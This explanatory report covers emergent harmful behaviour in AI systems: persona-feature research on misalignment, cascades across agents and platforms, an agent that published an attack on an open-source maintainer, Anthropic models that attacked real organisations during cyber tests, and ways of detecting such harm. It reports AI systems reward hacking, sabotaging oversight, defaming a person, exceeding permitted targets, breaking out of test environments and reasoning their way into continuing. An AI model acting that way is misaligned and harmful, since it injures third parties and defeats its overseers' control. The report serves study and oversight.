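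Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations. This separate network breaks them down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

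The team then ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and calculated the change in each of 2.1 million features:

Δᵢ = (average activation of feature i after training) − (average activation before)

Training changes many features that have nothing to do with misbehaviour, so a large Δ does not show that a feature causes anything. To find out, the researchers took 1,000 features whose activity had risen and steered the model with each of them. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction, dᵢ, to the model's activations, h, while it is writing:

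h′ = h + α dᵢ

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The researchers kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment and limited α so that at most a tenth of the answers became incoherent.

The most powerful of the ten features responded mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the team called it the toxic persona feature. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a cartoon villain. When they weakened it in models that had become misaligned, the bad behaviour subsided. The feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the team's tests detected any misbehaviour, so it might serve as an early warning. Several of the other features represented sarcasm.

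Work published in 2026 mostly supports the existence of such features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports them in four open models. In one, strengthening a single feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad data had reached at most 35 per cent. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Nadaf extracted a small group of persona directions from a model before any harmful training, then blocked them during the training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and Nadaf used only one medium-sized model. In that model, the teaching version of the insecure code produced at least as many misaligned answers as the original. *What Shapes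 Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's activations before fine-tuning can predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards, as one would expect if the training draws on something already in the model.

Whether that something is a single evil character is much less certain. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) asked misaligned models to choose between a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI as the better fit for themselves. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned one. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned one every time, although they too gave harmful answers at high rates. The researchers' preliminary look at the activations suggests that the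 models encode harmful behaviour and self-description separately, which is a simpler explanation than a consistent villain lying about itself.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose either end of the scale for 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48 per cent, so fine-tuning of any kind caused a good part of the damage.

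Other researchers question the evidence more broadly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment and at first found that a few dozen good examples reversed it and seemed to protect the model against further bad training. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The internal signs of misalignment reported in earlier work also did not consistently match the model's behaviour. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training makes a model worse if applied at some points in its pre-training and slightly safer at others. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, warn that vague concepts and fragile datasets lead researchers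 to read too much into what models do.

These objections count against the simple explanation that bad data activates a single villainous persona, but they do not refute the steering experiments, in which researchers changed a specific feature and the behaviour changed with it.

### Whether it happens by accident

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks emergent misalignment will rarely occur by accident. In comments published in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, he points out that fine-tuning on secure code and other harmless data almost never caused it in the original experiments. He adds that people with bad intentions can already train a model to misbehave, and that companies that offer fine-tuning of commercial models use security filters.

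Some later evidence supports him. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful persona features, and fine-tuned models on them. This human-written text, full of villains and domination, did not reliably cause misalignment. When the models did give more bad answers, many of their other answers became nonsense. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same documents made up to 10 per cent of answers misaligned. But companies often fine-tune on model-written answers, the more dangerous kind of text in this study, because they are cheap and already in the right format.

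Röttger's argument also assumes that bad training data looks bad. Wang and colleagues compared training on obviously wrong advice with training on subtly wrong, more technical advice, and found that the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. A model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors in a quarter of the answers were enough to cause mild misalignment in models trained on health advice, though for code the proportion had to reach three-quarters. A careful company would not knowingly accept either proportion, but it may not know the proportion if it buys its data or generates it with a model.

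Training on harmless wrong answers can also make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on incorrect solutions to arithmetic problems. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned 4 per cent of the time after training on mildly wrong solutions and more than 60 per cent of the time after training on the most absurd ones. The team then taught a model a single changed fact about recent events, which is closer to ordinary maintenance. The model became most misaligned when it learned to assert the new fact while its internal activity still represented the old one as true. The harm was smaller for 11 of the 12 facts when the training text described a coherent world in which the new fact was true. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the examples in any of these false-fact datasets, although it caught most of the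 openly harmful advice used for comparison. Related persona features could be used to detect that the data was false, but not to predict how much harm it would do.

Reinforcement learning can produce harmful behaviour without anyone writing a bad answer. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. The researchers rewarded errors on purpose, but a company can do so unintentionally through reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines this as behaviour that earns a high score while bypassing the goal the score was supposed to measure. For example, a coding model might end a program before the tests can run, so that no test fails.

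The evidence that reward hacking leads to wider harm is mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and others that found broader misalignment from reward hacking in a production training environment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent reward hacking from causing misalignment.

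OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a harmless accident of this type in the company's own models, which started to fill their answers with references to goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward for it happened to favour metaphors about creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, creature words increased by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it, even though OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt was present. Later fine-tuning data then included some of the model's own answers that mentioned goblins, which reinforced the habit.

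A behaviour trained into one role seems more likely to spread beyond it when the role resembles the model's normal personality. In experiments for *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers taught models to hack rewards while playing a particular role. For one role, reward hacking was 18.5 points stronger inside the role than outside it. When the researchers first trained the model to answer in that role much as it normally would, the difference vanished and the model hacked rewards both inside and outside the role.

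Röttger is therefore right that harmless data rarely causes serious harm, if "harmless" means accurate, balanced and honestly scored. That standard is demanding, and a company can fall short of it without intending harm. No one knows how often such failures lead to hate speech in a public chatbot. Simon McCallum of Victoria University of Wellington, commenting alongside Röttger, blames the MechaHitler episode on Musk's attempts to retrain Grok, but outsiders can't test this claim or Messing's similar suspicion.

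Developers may be able to foresee some of this spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models in many different ways and compared how often each misbehaved on the training topic (p_in) with how often it did so on another topic (p_out). The results fell close to a single line for each pair of topics:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

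Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent, and α and β are the line's intercept and slope. Once researchers have measured the line on some models, they can estimate how far the behaviour spreads in another model from its behaviour on the training topic alone. The estimates were good for sycophancy and rougher for unsafe advice. For sycophancy the line was close to p_out = p_in, so a model that learns to flatter people about legal questions will flatter them about their finances nearly as often. A developer can use this method only for a behaviour it has thought to measure, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy on any topic.

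## How agents, tools and platforms produce harm together

When Grok 4 searched for its own surname and found a meme about an earlier Grok, one system's output became another's input. Many products are now designed to work this way, with programs passing text, scores and commands to one another. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools, can take a long series of actions without a person approving each step.

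Errors add up along a chain of components. If each of ten components works correctly 98 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain works about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). Real chains can be less reliable, because a later component often uses an earlier one's faulty output as if it were correct.

### Cascades through components and companies

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this build-up a cascade. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that a company offers to its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the messages as a mental-health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. A language model then writes a reply accordingly. The company now has a formal report on an employee who may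 only have had a stressful day.

No component in this example has an obvious defect. The recent messages were relevant, a cautious classifier should react to them, and the language model responded sensibly to the crisis described in its context. Neumann and Singh call this a component cascade.

The term stakeholder cascade describes the same process seen through the organisations involved, each of which usually sees and controls only its own part. The classifier's vendor may not know that a positive result leads to a formal report, and the employer may not know how readily the classifier gives a positive result. An agent chooses its tools as it works, so the chain can also change from one request to the next, and nobody can then inspect the whole chain in advance.

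A cascade of this kind happened at Facebook in 2017, without a language model. That September, the news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could target people whom Facebook had grouped under headings such as "Jew hater" and "How to burn jews". Facebook's software had generated the headings automatically from the profiles of a few users who had entered these phrases as their field of study or employer. "Jew hater" contained about 2,300 people, too few for a campaign, so the advertising tool suggested adding people interested in the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms in the United States. ProPublica spent $30 on three test advertisements aimed at these and similar groups, and Facebook approved them within 15 minutes.

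Without the software, a bigoted profile entry might have reached only the user's friends. The software turned such entries into categories that Facebook sold to advertisers, and the suggestion tool offered ways to enlarge the audience. Facebook removed the categories after ProPublica asked about them. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, wrote that the company had never intended or anticipated such a use, and accepted that this was Facebook's fault. She was right to accept fault, because a company that makes categories out of whatever two billion people type should expect some of them to be hateful.

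### Feedback

In the Facebook case, information moved in one direction. Harm can grow much faster when a system's output returns to it as input. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses Jochen Fromm's classification, which sorts emergent behaviour by how the whole system affects its parts.

| Type | Feedback from the whole to its parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
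| I, simple | None | Someone winds a watch, the spring drives the gears, and the hands show the time |
| II, weak | A loop that either settles down or runs away | Models put false statements on the web, and developers train new models on them |
| III, multiple | Many loops, some fast and some slow | A misread vaccine study starts an angry discussion, which raises its ranking and brings in more people |
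| IV, strong | Loops at many levels, which create entirely new kinds of system | Life develops, and later culture |

Darius and colleagues set aside type IV because they know of no AI system that fits it. They also set aside type I because, they say, it covers only predictable machines and passive things such as water molecules. Setting aside type I seems hasty, since the mental-health chatbot and Facebook's categories both cause harm without feedback.

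Whether a type II loop settles down depends on whether something in it pushes back. Suppose that false statements make up a share s of the text on some subject, that each round of training and publishing multiplies this share by g, and that people then correct a fraction c of them:

sₙ₊₁ = g(1 − c)sₙ

If g is 1.2 and nobody corrects anything, the share of false statements grows by a fifth each round, from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent after ten rounds. If people correct a quarter of the false statements each round, the share falls to about 0.35 per cent instead. These numbers are illustrative, but references to goblins in the answers of OpenAI's models spread partly through a similar loop, when the company trained models on earlier answers that mentioned goblins.

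Social media platforms combine several such loops. A ranking system that promotes posts with many replies can spread hatred or falsehood without any rule that favours them. If an outrageous post draws more replies than a careful one, more people see it, some of them reply, and its ranking rises again. Users also learn what gets a response. Corrections work more slowly, and Darius and colleagues note that corrections may have little effect on a group that has already formed around a false claim.

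Ranking is only one cause, however. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment by Larooij and Törnberg in which AI agents formed opposing echo chambers, groups that mostly repeat their own views, on a social network used only by agents and with no recommendation algorithm. Removing the ranking system from a platform full of agents might therefore reduce the problem without solving it.

Investigators can use the classification to decide where to look for a loop, but not to predict what the loop will produce, as Darius and colleagues acknowledge.

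### A bias that appears only in a group

A company could test an agent for bias, find none, and still get a biased result from a group of identical agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, demonstrated this with a game played in groups of 24 agents running on the same language model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds but was not told in its prompt that it belonged to a group.

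The researchers ran the game with four models, three from Meta's Llama family and one version of Claude. The names were single letters, and with ten to choose from, every group came to agree on one. The groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even though no letter was better than another and each should have won about equally often.

To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first moves, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It chose M 48.7 per cent of the time on the second move and 56.3 per cent on the third. From then on, agents were more likely to meet others who had chosen M and to score by choosing it themselves, so the preference reinforced itself. Groups of all four models developed a preference between the two letters, though none of the models began with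 a significant one.

The bias came from how the model reacted to its history. After a match, an agent nearly always kept its letter, and after a single mismatch it nearly always switched. But an agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time, although an unbiased agent would treat the two cases alike. The individual model was therefore biased all along, but only in situations that playing in a group created and a test of its first move could not cover.

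Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the rival letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the letter that usually lost without any such agents. In the other cases, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

A preference for M harms nobody, and the researchers have not shown that groups of agents develop racial or religious prejudice in the same way. They also paired agents at random and never mixed different models. But the experiment does show that finding no bias in one agent with an empty memory is weak evidence of how a group will behave when its members remember one another's choices.

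### An agent that attacked a named person

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change that the agent submitted. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. According to 404 Media, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

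The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduces the statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, answer comments and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied telling it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it appeared. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that "not" is missing. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack.

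The agent also had a file of standing instructions about its personality, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to "stand down" or let humans "bully or intimidate" it. Nothing in the file called for personal attacks, and one rule was not to be an "asshole". But a model following these instructions could easily classify a rejected contribution as bullying, and the agent had a blog where it could respond.

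It is unclear who wrote the most combative lines in the agent's personality file. The software, OpenClaw, lets an agent edit this file itself, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. If the agent added that line, its own output became a permanent instruction, which is a type II loop inside a single agent. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment".

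Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it. His main evidence is that the agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it very likely that software was doing the work, but an operator can send an instruction at any time, and nobody outside has the private messages. The attack was emergent if the operator's account is true, but it counts as instructed harm if the operator ordered it.

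The technology site Ars Technica then added to the damage by covering the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot could not open his blog, which blocks such programs, and invented plausible quotations instead. He also estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

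Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that operators who give agents broad instructions may be hard to hold liable. They use the example of an imaginary agent that answers a lawful request by sending out other agents to infringe copyright.

### Tests connected to the real internet

Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed in 2026 that four of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the incidents, and the company found the fourth in a later search. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

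Claude Opus 4.7 attacked and took data from a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application after failing to reach its assigned target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

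The instruction contributed by telling the models to break into something without saying which systems they could attack. The statement that they had no internet access was also a description rather than a rule, so once it proved false, it no longer restrained them and even gave them a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open.

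The misconfiguration that gave the models access to real targets resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Neither company noticed it at the time, though both could have checked the connection beforehand or monitored the tests as they ran. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a failure of the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures.

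That explanation leaves out the models' judgement. Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that assessment, saying it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes their behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

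Anthropic based this mainly on reading the models' actions and written reasoning. It also restarted three of the models partway through the recorded incidents, in some cases with altered information:

| Model | What it did during the incident | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was a permitted target and continued | Attacked much less often when given clues that it lacked permission |
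| Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the real internet but kept concluding that it was in a simulation | Continued despite stronger signs, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped | Usually continued the attack |

The research model's decision to stop may therefore have been lucky. Reruns with Opus 4.7 suggest that clearly stating which targets were permitted would have prevented many of its attacks. A better prompt might have made less difference for Mythos 5. It took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in a simulated version of its test, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

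A separate incident also suggests that the misconfiguration was not solely to blame. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model again took unauthorised actions on real systems. Anthropic believes that its own four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. That is consistent with the institute's result, because isolation prevents a reckless model from reaching anyone without making it less reckless.

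Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. It suspects that training tasks which rewarded cheating contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

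## How the behaviour is detected

A company can catch harmful behaviour in tests before release, during a trial with a small group of users, through automatic monitoring of live replies, or from users' complaints. Otherwise, it may hear about the problem from a journalist, as Facebook did from ProPublica. More people see the harm at each later stage, so companies have good reason to rely on early tests. But emergent behaviour is hard to find in early tests because it depends on how several factors combine.

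### Testing combinations

According to Neumann and Singh, auditors mostly examine a model by itself, or change one component and leave the rest alone. Neither method can reveal a fault that appears only when two components change together. Auditors who test the finished application may see such a fault, but often cannot tell which component caused it. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) cites market simulations in which individually well-aligned AI agents coordinated on prices above the competitive level.

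Testing every configuration is rarely possible. Suppose a chatbot has 20 settings that are either on or off, such as web search, memory or a particular line in the system prompt. There are 760 ways to set two of them (190 pairs with four states each), 9,120 ways to set three (1,140 triples with eight states each) and 1,048,576 ways to set all 20 (2²⁰).

Combinatorial testing saves work by checking many pairs at once, since a single run fixes all 20 settings and therefore covers one state of every pair. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the smallest number of runs, n, that covers every state of every pair among k settings. It is the smallest n for which

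C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Seven runs are enough for up to 15 settings and eight for up to 35, so a chatbot with 20 settings needs eight.

To build such a test, an engineer turns every setting off in the first run, then turns each setting on in a different four of the remaining seven runs. Any two settings are both off in the first run. They are both on in at least one later run, because two groups of four chosen from seven runs must overlap. Each is also on in some run where the other is off, because the two groups are the same size but not identical.

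A small set of test runs can find most faults in ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that most software failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer on three or more. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six. For strong assurance, it recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors, though this may still miss some defects. Covering larger combinations takes more runs, but still far fewer than testing every configuration. In an example from NASA, ten two-valued settings have 1,024 possible configurations, but 13 runs cover every combination of values for any three settings.

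Language models make these guarantees weaker. Their output is partly random, so a run can include a dangerous combination and still produce a harmless reply. If the harm is as rare as with the prompt that made OLMo toxic 3 times in 100, an engineer may have to repeat each run about 100 times to be fairly sure of seeing it. That is practical for eight runs. Conversations are harder to cover than on-off settings because "hostile thread" stands for an unlimited number of texts. *M³-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, points out that the guarantee depends on how the tester divides the system into factors.

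Testing factors in pairs can miss behaviour that requires three or more factors together. xAI identified three instructions as the main causes of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. If the posts required all three instructions and a hostile thread, four factors had to be present at once. Four on-off factors have 16 possible combinations, and eight runs can cover at most half of them.

*TestifAI* (2026) adds that these sets of runs, called covering arrays, do not predict what untested combinations will do. Statistical designs can estimate some of this. *TCARD* (2026) combined 15 optional prompt instructions three at a time, which allows 455 prompts, and tested 21 of them on the same 200 maths problems to measure how the instructions affected a model's accuracy. The approach could also work for harmful output, but 21 results are too few to estimate the separate effects of all 105 pairs of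 instructions.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a company samples 3,000 replies that are typical of real use and finds no hate speech. The true rate, p, could still be as high as the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1 per cent

If a chatbot gives no hateful replies in testing, its true rate of hateful replies could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of replies tested, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 replies with none hateful, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 10,000 hateful replies among 10 million. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 replies with none hateful.

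Recent results for particular models need the same caution. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write both hateful text and neutral or positive text about 34 identity groups, directly and with two known jailbreaks. They labelled none of the 1,836 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as hateful, compared with 1,253 replies from a model by the French company Mistral. Safeguards clearly differ a great deal, but GPT-5-nano's true rate of hateful replies to these prompts could still be about 0.16 per cent, and the test provides little evidence about newer jailbreaks.

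Whether an AI system passes a test also depends on what the test checks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs of AI agents and found 170 silent failures, in which the agents left out security measures that ordinary software tests did not check.

### Looking for trouble on purpose

Random sampling usually misses the rare conversations in which a chatbot turns hateful, so companies also use adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. A tester might paste in an extremist thread, ask leading questions about a surname, or combine a persona with a web search. Skilled testers can notice behaviour that no scoring rule covers, but they are slow and can test only what they think of.

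AI auditors can try far more combinations. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a method for testing agents that use tools. A language model receives the list of tools and proposes sequences of actions that a real user might trigger. It then works out how each sequence could end badly and turns the dangerous ones into tests. The method starts with general descriptions because there are fewer of them than finished tests. *STELLAR* (2026) applies automated search to several products, including a BMW navigation assistant, and uses another model to judge whether each reply passes.

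Adversarial tests show what a system can do, but not how often it will do it. Five hateful replies to 100 hostile prompts do not imply a rate of 5 per cent in public use, because ordinary users write different prompts. A company therefore needs to test with ordinary prompts as well, and both kinds of test depend on a judge, human or automatic, to recognise hate speech.

### Signs inside the model

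A developer can also look for changes in the model's internal activity before its answers become harmful. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature change when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while misalignment still scored zero on their tests. This happened with both insecure code and bad health advice.

The feature separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones, and a single prompt was enough to do this. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model had become more deceptive, but the main misalignment test had missed the change.

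These results do not show that a model with a raised feature will later misbehave. The models with 5 per cent bad data might have remained harmless in use, and the signal would still have correctly indicated a problem in their training data. A developer could reasonably respond by checking the data, which takes little effort, rather than scrapping the model.

Monitoring a known problem is also easier than discovering a new one. Wang and colleagues originally found the toxic persona feature using prompts that already revealed the misbehaviour. When they ranked the features using only the training data, it still came within the top 100, but someone would have to examine all 100 and recognise the dangerous ones. They also studied a short period of fine-tuning, and warn that longer and more varied training may need other tools.

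The feature responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, so a developer might also be able to monitor it during live conversations. A deployer that rents the model and sees only its text usually can't.

### Limited release

A trial release exposes the whole system to real conversations while limiting the number of people affected. Suppose a company sends 1 per cent of 10 million daily replies through a new version. If 0.1 per cent of the new version's replies are hateful, the trial will produce about 100 of them in a day. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the company should expect one a day, with a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

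The company still has to recognise the harm. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers. The choice of users also matters, since a trial among employees or enthusiastic volunteers may include none of the hostile threads in which a public bot goes wrong.

### Monitoring live replies

Filters can check a model's replies, and Full Fact points out that they can also stop a question before it reaches the model. A hate-speech classifier is a model that gives each text a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which a text is blocked or flagged. A lower threshold catches more hate speech but causes more false alarms.

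When hate speech is rare, even a very good classifier is mostly wrong when it flags something. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of hateful replies and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 reply in 100,000 is hateful, 10 million replies include 100 hateful ones. The classifier catches 95 of these and also flags about 10,000 harmless replies:

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99 per cent of the classifier's alarms are therefore false. A company might accept this if it blocks flagged replies automatically, since it loses only one harmless reply in a thousand. If employees review the flagged replies, they have to read more than 100 for each hateful one they find. Running a second classifier with the same error rates on the flagged replies would leave about 90 hateful replies and 10 harmless ones if the two made their mistakes independently, but models trained on similar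 data probably won't.

The total number of alarms can be useful even when individual alarms are not. A daily total of 10,095 would vary by about 100 by chance. If a faulty update raised the number of hateful replies from 100 to 5,000, the total would rise to about 14,700, and the company could see that something had changed before anyone read a reply.

Real classifiers are less accurate than this example, at least on difficult text. Becker and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to detect hateful text and compared its labels with their own on 900 samples. It detected 91.9 per cent of the hateful texts, and 78.5 per cent of the texts it labelled hateful were hateful. On the original HateBench collection, it wrongly labelled 748 of about 4,200 harmless texts (about 18 per cent) as hateful. This error rate would probably be much lower in ordinary conversation, because every text in the collection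 concerns an identity group and many contain profanity.

The judge's accuracy on the original collection also depended on the group. Becker and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts that the judge flagged with the share of flagged texts that were hateful. The score was 0.96 for text about Christians, 0.76 for text about Black people and 0.75 for text about Asian people. A company that checks only the average could miss that the judge protects particular groups poorly or blocks too much text about them.

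Indirect hate speech is harder to detect than open abuse. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) rewrites openly hateful claims as 4,745 calm arguments. One example says that groups that increase crime harm the community and that a particular group has increased crime in the town, leaving readers to conclude that the group should be expelled. Specialised classifiers, general language models and safety models all did worse on these arguments than on open hate. Some drop was likely because the researchers used a safety filter to select the text. But a chatbot's replies can avoid obvious abuse in the same way. For example, Grok's "every damn time" contained no slur or threat.

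Quotation causes a different problem, since a chatbot that explains why a slur is offensive may use the same word as one that insults somebody. Descriptions of hateful events may also contain no hateful words. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a report about an antisemitic incident that received low toxicity scores from Perspective API, a popular classifier that Google is shutting down. Those scores are right for a filter, because the report is not itself hateful, but a company that used the same tool to sort complaints would overlook the report. GPT-4o also failed to identify the incident as antisemitic until the researchers added definitions to its prompt. This single example does not give an error rate.

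### Reports from users and outsiders

Users can recognise a coded phrase that a classifier misses, and they see the surrounding conversation. But their reports are an uneven sample, because the only person who sees a hateful reply in a private chat may be the user who wanted it. The people it attacks can also see it if it appears in a public thread, but by then the harm has occurred.

Outsiders can find patterns that no single user would notice, as the French outlet Next did when it tried variations of "I'm alone with" on three chatbots. Civil-society groups already do similar work for incidents involving people. The AMCHA Initiative tracks antisemitism at US universities through news, social media and submitted reports, and a staff member verifies each case. Halevy and colleagues found that language models could help pick out relevant reports from college newspapers, but would need to improve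 substantially before anyone could rely on them fully.

### Legal duties to report and audit

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe how these two laws differ from California's. The texts of the three laws are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

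| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Anonymised state summaries | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |
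| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

A hate-speech incident would almost never qualify. All three laws count theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if the result is death or injury. They also count cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and harm from such a risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight.

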